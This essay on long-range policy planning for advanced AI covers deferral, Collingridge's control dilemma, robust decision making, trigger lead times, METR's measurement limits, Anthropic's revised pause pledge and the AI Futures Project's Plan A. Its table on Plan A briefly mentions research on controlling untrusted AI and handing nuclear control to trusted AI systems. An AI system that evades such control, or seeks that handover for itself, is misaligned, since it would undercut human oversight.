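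Other work takes time, and superintelligence may not shorten it much. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty. People who will make the important decisions need to learn the background beforehand, because they may not be able to catch up once events accelerate. Fixed terms of office are another reason to act early. A president elected in 2028 for four years will probably still be in charge in 2031, whatever AI can do by then, so anyone who wants a more responsible person in that position has to act before the election.

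Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after an intelligence explosion and an 80% chance of controlling nothing. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20%. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the guarantee is worth 0.45 to it and the gamble only 0.2. Its stronger rival might also accept a guaranteed 80% rather than risk losing everything. But once the rival has won, keeping the agreement would mean giving up a fifth of what it controls for nothing in return. The countries therefore have to sign early, and for the agreement to hold they also need a way to bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very challenging.

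Bargaining power can disappear in the same way. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies today by refusing to work for the irresponsible ones. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest they organise soon.

Finally, people can influence who gets AI advice, when they get it, and what it is like. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful systems available to the public. If the procurement rules stay the same, a government could be unable to use excellent AI help in a crisis, even though that help exists. Officials might also ignore good advice because they don't trust it, or prefer a system that flatters them. Developers are already deciding how their systems should respond to such users, and later systems may inherit those decisions.

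In Ord's calculation, work of this kind raises p, the chance that help arrives in time. Suppose the planner has deferred a hundred questions, each with a 50% chance of getting proper attention before anyone needs the answer. If better procurement rules raise that chance to 60%, ten more questions will get that attention on average, which is worth more than almost any single question.

### Questions to ask about any problem

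A planner can turn these arguments into a series of questions:

1. What decision would the work inform, and when will someone make it?
2. How likely is it that much better help will exist by then, and that the people deciding will be able to use it and trust it?
3. Will any opportunity close before the help arrives, because of a precedent, an election, or the emergence of a winner?
4. Which steps have to follow one another, and will there be time for them after the help arrives?
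5. How much of the work would still be useful if the world changes in ways she doesn't expect?
6. What is the smallest piece worth doing today?

The order of the questions matters because nobody can judge whether help will come in time without knowing when the decision must be made. The last question applies even to deferred problems.

Suppose a college asks the labour planner which trades it should teach in 2045. It won't need the answer until about 2043. She thinks there is at least a 90% chance that the ministry will have much better help by then, and it will certainly know more about which jobs exist. The college loses no opportunity by waiting, and since a syllabus takes perhaps a year to write, there will still be time to write one before 2045. Most of what she wrote today would probably be wrong. She should defer the question, but spend an afternoon checking that the college isn't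 about to sign a twenty-year contract for equipment that suits only one trade.

Now suppose she wants ten competing AI companies to agree to put 20% of any enormous extra profits into a fund for workers who lose their jobs. Each company thinks it has a 10% chance of making an extra £100 billion. Before anyone knows which company will win, the promise costs each one £2 billion on average. Afterwards, it would cost the winner £20 billion and the other nine nothing. If the government can offer each company something worth £3 billion in return, such as settled rules on liability, all ten have a reason to sign now, but the winner wouldn't sign later.

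She expects one company to pull ahead in about 2030. Better AI advice might improve the promise's wording before then, but it couldn't make the companies uncertain again about who will win once one is ahead. The promise would be useful whichever company won and whichever jobs disappeared, provided that courts could still enforce it. The ministry would have to agree terms with the companies before parliament could pass a law to enforce them, which might take three years in total, so she should begin in 2027. She could start by sending a two-page draft to all ten companies to find out which would refuse to sign.

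## Planning for later phases that cannot be forecast

A planner who waits to see what a technology does may find that she can no longer change it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still steer a young technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow".

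### Decisions that are easy to correct

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The harms are now obvious, but cars have become entrenched, Collingridge's term for when so much else depends on a technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

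Most earlier attempts to escape the dilemma aimed to improve prediction. Collingridge thought this would fail, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that Collingridge associated with technologies that are hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from standard parts, and the American space shuttle. When the cost of correcting a mistake was unknown, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the choice turned out to be wrong.

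Suppose the labour planner needs a new computer system for benefit claims. One national system would cost £500 million. Ten regional systems would cost £60 million each, or £600 million altogether, but the ministry could test the design in one region before buying the rest. If the design is wrong, the ministry must scrap whatever it has built and start again at the same prices. With a 30% chance of a wrong design, the national system costs £650 million on average and the regional ones £618 million. The regional systems cost less on average whenever the chance of a wrong design is above about 23%.

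This advice covers single decisions. A planner preparing for several decades also needs a way to choose what to work towards, which policies to adopt and when to change them.

### Aiming for a good position

Planners who can't forecast later phases may still know what they would like to have in place when the early phase ends. The Forethought researchers who recommend deferring most later questions suggest looking now for features of the world at the end of the early phase that would make later phases more likely to go well. Their examples include how widely people share power, which institutions survive, and whether anyone has used up a critical resource. They are sceptical of working backwards from an ideal distant future, because this means reasoning through several eras in which people will have options that nobody has thought of yet.

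A planner could do this in five steps:

1. Choose the marker that ends the early phase.
2. List the things that would be useful in almost any later phase.
3. Measure each of them today and set a minimum for the end of the phase.
4. Work out what could push each one below its minimum, and which of those changes would be hard to reverse.
5. Concentrate on the ones she can influence.

The planner's marker might again be the point where half of all benefit claims are settled without a caseworker. She doesn't know what the benefits system will be for after that, but she can see that the government will be in a weak position if one company's software decides 90% of claims and nobody else knows how to do it. She might limit any one supplier to 40% of claims and keep enough trained caseworkers to handle urgent claims by hand. She might also require every automated rule to have a named official who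 can suspend it within a day.

These targets are deliberately rough. If she specified the ideal number of caseworkers for 2045, she would be back to writing the forty-year blueprint.

People will also disagree about what counts as a good position. An institution that survives the early phase may be one that should have closed, and a government that can easily reverse its mistakes can also easily reverse a reform that protected its critics. A planner can defend a limit on suppliers to almost anyone, but the goal "preserve our institutions" doesn't specify which institutions to preserve or who should benefit.

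### Policies that do acceptably across many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method now known as robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or even millions of possible futures. They look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, rather than the best one for the most likely future. They then search for the futures in which it fails, change it to deal with those failures, and test it again.

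A planner can do a small version of this by hand, using futures that others have already written. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In the mildest, Slow Burn, few firms adopt AI and job losses stay within certain sectors. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes one called Plateau, in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

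Suppose the planner compares three policies in three futures. The table gives invented figures for each policy's benefits minus its costs, in billions of pounds. Her regret in a given future is how much worse her chosen policy does than the best of the three in that future.

| Policy | AI slows | AI continues | AI takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining colleges | 4 | 10 | −8 | 28 |
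| Cash payments to everyone | −6 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Benefits that can expand quickly | 1 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

The expandable benefits are not the best policy in any of the futures, but they are always close to the best. If the planner has rough probabilities and considers the first two futures equally likely, the expandable benefits have the highest average result as long as the chance that AI takes off is between about 14% and 48%. Two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 45% could therefore agree on the policy. If the planner were 80% sure that AI would take off, choosing the expandable benefits would mean accepting a lower average result for the sake of safety.

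The method's weakness is that it covers only the futures somebody has thought of. Suppose the planner has overlooked one in which wages collapse, and the government's tax revenue with them. The colleges then lose £10 billion, the expandable benefits £45 billion and the cash payments £60 billion. The largest regret for the expandable benefits rises from 6 to 35, and the colleges, at 28, become the safest choice. She can repair the policy by paying for the benefits with a tax that doesn't depend on wages, but only if she has thought of this future.

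Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that should hold their value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it arrives by an unexpected technical route. For governments, they recommend technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. These investments help governments find out what is happening and respond to it, although someone still has to decide what the response should be. They therefore depend less on the list of possible futures than a retraining college would.

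### Plans that change when something happens

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) sets out a method for planning a sequence of policies, using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as its example. The planner first works out the conditions under which each policy would stop working, then arranges the policies into possible sequences. She decides what to monitor and which triggers would prompt a move from one policy to the next. She then carries out the first policy, taking care not to block the later ones.

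A town's sea wall might be high enough until the sea rises by 40 centimetres. The town could then raise the wall, which would protect it up to 80 centimetres, or move people inland. The engineers need to measure the sea level, start work early enough, and keep houses off the land where the higher wall would go. They can do this without knowing whether the sea will rise by 40 centimetres in 2050 or 2080. The plan depends on how much has changed rather than on the date, as a well-chosen phase boundary does.

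AI progress is harder to measure than sea level. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, multiweek software projects and the automation of half of AI research, but only as examples, and a government would have to choose its own thresholds. Large language models wrote most of the first draft of their RAND report, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

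Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people tend to argue about their importance once AI has crossed them. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

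A trigger can instead require a decision without specifying what it will be. The planner might propose that if clerical hiring of people under 25 falls by 20% in a year, ministers must meet within thirty days and publish what they intend to do. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary meeting. Automatic responses make more sense where delay is dangerous and the action is easy to undo, as when suspending software that has started rejecting every claim.

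Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking several imperfect indicators rather than one, and checking them more than once a year. This helps, but more indicators mean more false alarms. If the planner watches ten unrelated indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 40%. If she acts only when at least two go off, her chance of acting on false alarms alone falls to about 9%, but she may respond later when the danger is real.

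### The lead-time test

A trigger is useful only if there is still time to act when it goes off. Suppose a defence takes five years to build, and the first reliable warning will come two years before the defence is needed. Building must start three years before the warning, so planners cannot use that warning as the trigger to start.

To apply the test, the planner subtracts the warning time from the lead time. If the result is zero or less, she can wait for the trigger. If it is positive, she must start that many years before the warning, find an earlier signal, or shorten the work. The lead time should include the time people need to confirm the warning and agree on what to do. If that takes a year, the five-year defence takes six, and work has to begin four years before the warning.

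A ministry can often split the work on a defence into preparation and construction. Suppose the defence is a second payment network that would keep paying benefits if an AI-assisted attack disabled the first. Passing the law, finding the sites and training the engineers takes three years and costs £30 million, and construction takes two years and costs £70 million. If the ministry does the preparation now, it can wait for the warning before it starts building.

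Suppose there is a 20% chance that the country will ever need the network, and that being without it would then cost £1 billion. Building everything now costs £100 million. If the warning always comes when it should, building in two stages costs £44 million on average, because the ministry will probably never pay for construction. If one real danger in four arrives without a warning, the average cost, including the damage, rises to about £90 million. If one in three arrives without a warning, the average is about £106 million, and building everything now would be better. Waiting therefore saves money only if the warning is fairly reliable.

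AI might also shorten the lead time. AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that advanced AI will let countries design and deploy defences, and systems for checking that rivals keep agreements, much faster than they can now. Governments could then continue with competitive policies for now and still switch to safer, cooperative ones at a late stage, if they had worked out the concepts and contingency plans beforehand.

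This would help if AI sped up the defence more than the danger. If it cut the five-year lead time to two years and left the warning at two years, the planner could wait for the trigger before starting. But if AI also shortened the warning to six months, she would still have to start eighteen months before the trigger. Concepts and plans are worth preparing early in either case, because they are cheap and a government that has to switch quickly will have no time to write them.

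### An indicator that ran out and a pledge that changed

Planning with triggers also requires instruments that keep working and people who keep their commitments. Two events in 2026 showed how each can fail.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it could report only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

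A project that takes one person two working weeks is about 80 hours long, five times METR's 16-hour limit. So a government that had adopted the trigger about multiweek software projects and relied on METR's measure could no longer have measured progress reliably by the time AI approached the threshold. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 80 in about nine months, and the existing tests couldn't reliably show where in that range it was.

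Before adopting a trigger, the planner should therefore check that her instrument can measure well beyond it. She should also decide in advance what to do if the instrument stops working. An indicator that goes off the top of its scale is a sign of rapid change, so that might justify holding the review early.

The second event was a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous AI systems. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge before events had tested it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

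There is a reasonable argument for the change, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and such a commitment gets harder to keep as the time to act on it approaches. Anyone who had planned around the pause would have needed a new plan. A planner who relies on someone else's promise should find out who can change it, how quickly, and what they would gain by changing it when she needs it.

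This partly conflicts with Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct, because a promise that its maker can easily change gives other people little protection. One compromise is to allow changes only after a period of notice. If a company had to give three years' notice before abandoning a safeguard, a government that needed three years to build a substitute would have it ready in time. With only three months' notice, the government would have neither the safeguard nor a substitute for two years and nine months.

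### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which covers both the early and later phases of the transition to advanced AI. It describes year by year what the group thinks people should do, rather than predicting what they will do. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

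The table follows *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a description of the plan by one of its contributors, except that the last column is an assessment of what anyone could usefully do now.

| Period | What happens in Plan A | What people could prepare now |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two governments take control of the supply of AI chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect | Devices for monitoring the data centres, which would take one or two years to develop |
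| Early 2030s | They raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate | Ways of measuring capability that both sides accept |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at roughly the level of the best human minds and use these systems to work out how to make AI trustworthy | Secure data centres and research on controlling untrusted AI |
| Around 2040 | They give trusted AI systems final control over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | Very little |

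For the late 2020s, *AI 2040* names the companies that design the chips and the factories that make them, and explains how inspectors could trace old chips through customer records. Someone could start on parts of this plan next week. For the later years, it mostly describes results that the AI systems themselves would have to achieve, such as cured diseases and a solution to the problem of trusting AI. In an online discussion, one co-author explained that the paper sketches concrete solutions for the final stage to show what they might look like, but that in practice people should mostly be handing over to AI systems by then.

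The plan's numbers, however, stay precise throughout. An annual payment to every citizen grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Inspectors could check the figure of 98.5% of chips against sales records, but the payment depends on an economic model in which growth can exceed 100% a year. The date of 2040 is even less firm. Astral Codex Ten says that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long.

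The early part of the plan has a different weakness, since its politics are much less certain than its engineering. The plan assumes that America makes only good decisions, although it tries to portray other countries realistically. One reader of the announcement doubted that American leaders would see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and thought the plan overlooked the possibility that the government would take over the AI companies. The first steps are detailed enough to carry out, but that detail doesn't make it likely that anyone will do so.

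Plan A's timetable is based partly on estimates of how long the agreement could last. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear treaties between America and Russia that lasted decades, and one with Iran that barely lasted two years. If an agreement had a 7% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 48% chance of surviving ten years but only about a 3% chance of surviving fifty. Either country might also secretly keep the missing 1.5% of chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. These rough figures give the planners a reason to finish within about ten years, even though they can't predict what the world will look like at the end.

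The plan also tries to protect the starting position for later phases. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers organisation *80,000 Hours*, describes the delay as a decade of spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible. This would take constant effort. If two economies of equal size grew at 100% and 150% a year, the faster one would be about nine times as large as the other after ten years, so the plan restricts AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides can monitor.

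Even with this slowdown, most of the labour planner's assumptions would be out of date. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### What it costs to keep options open

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Genus and Stirling note that many small units give people more choices later but lose the economies of scale of a few large ones. The planner's regional computer systems, for example, cost £100 million more than the national one if the first design works.

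Croy raises a more basic objection. Collingridge recommended flexibility because people can't predict a technology's effects, but they can't judge how much flexibility is worthwhile without predicting something. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it would be a problem. The mistakes that flexibility is meant to guard against may also turn out to be rare or trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be more reasonable to choose a faster but less flexible approach.

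He also denies that some decisions simply leave more options open than others. He argues that every choice closes some options and opens new ones, and that what matters is whether people will want the options that remain. He therefore settles for a weaker rule than Collingridge's, that people developing a technology should include some easily corrected versions among the alternatives.

His objection is strongest when people know almost nothing. But as he points out, they usually know something, and in 1990 they could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol cars. A rough forecast is often enough. The planner only needs to know whether the chance that her computer system has the wrong design is above 23%. If similar projects have failed about half the time, she can pay for the flexible version with some confidence.

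The drawbacks of preparation are also easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues observe that a disaster makes a lack of preparation obvious, but nobody can count the inventions never pursued because of a badly designed rule. They add that if a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify spending, it can justify almost any amount. Slowing a technology down also delays its benefits. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that if the world waits long enough for safe AI, the danger from wars and pandemics that AI might have prevented will exceed the danger from AI itself.

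A policy that keeps options open can also make some of the outcomes it prepares for more likely. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast seems to have been right. The labour planner's expandable benefits could have a similar effect. If employers know that the state will support anyone they dismiss, they may automate sooner, making the unemployment she was insuring against more likely.

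Delay also favours whoever is in charge in the meantime. Plan A is meant to spread power widely, but it first gives two governments control over nearly all the world's AI chips. Other countries could join, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers who don't really have a vote, so the agreement may not keep options open for a country like Brazil. Sarma and colleagues also warn that strict rules on AI can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over new ones, which often can't.

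Even the wording of a temporary measure can favour one side. Suppose the planner wants to ban automated refusals of benefits for two years while the ministry learns how well the software works. If the ban ends automatically, its supporters must win a vote to extend it, but if it continues until parliament repeals it, the software companies must win a vote to end it. In a divided parliament where neither side can win a vote, this choice alone could decide whether software may refuse claims ten years later.
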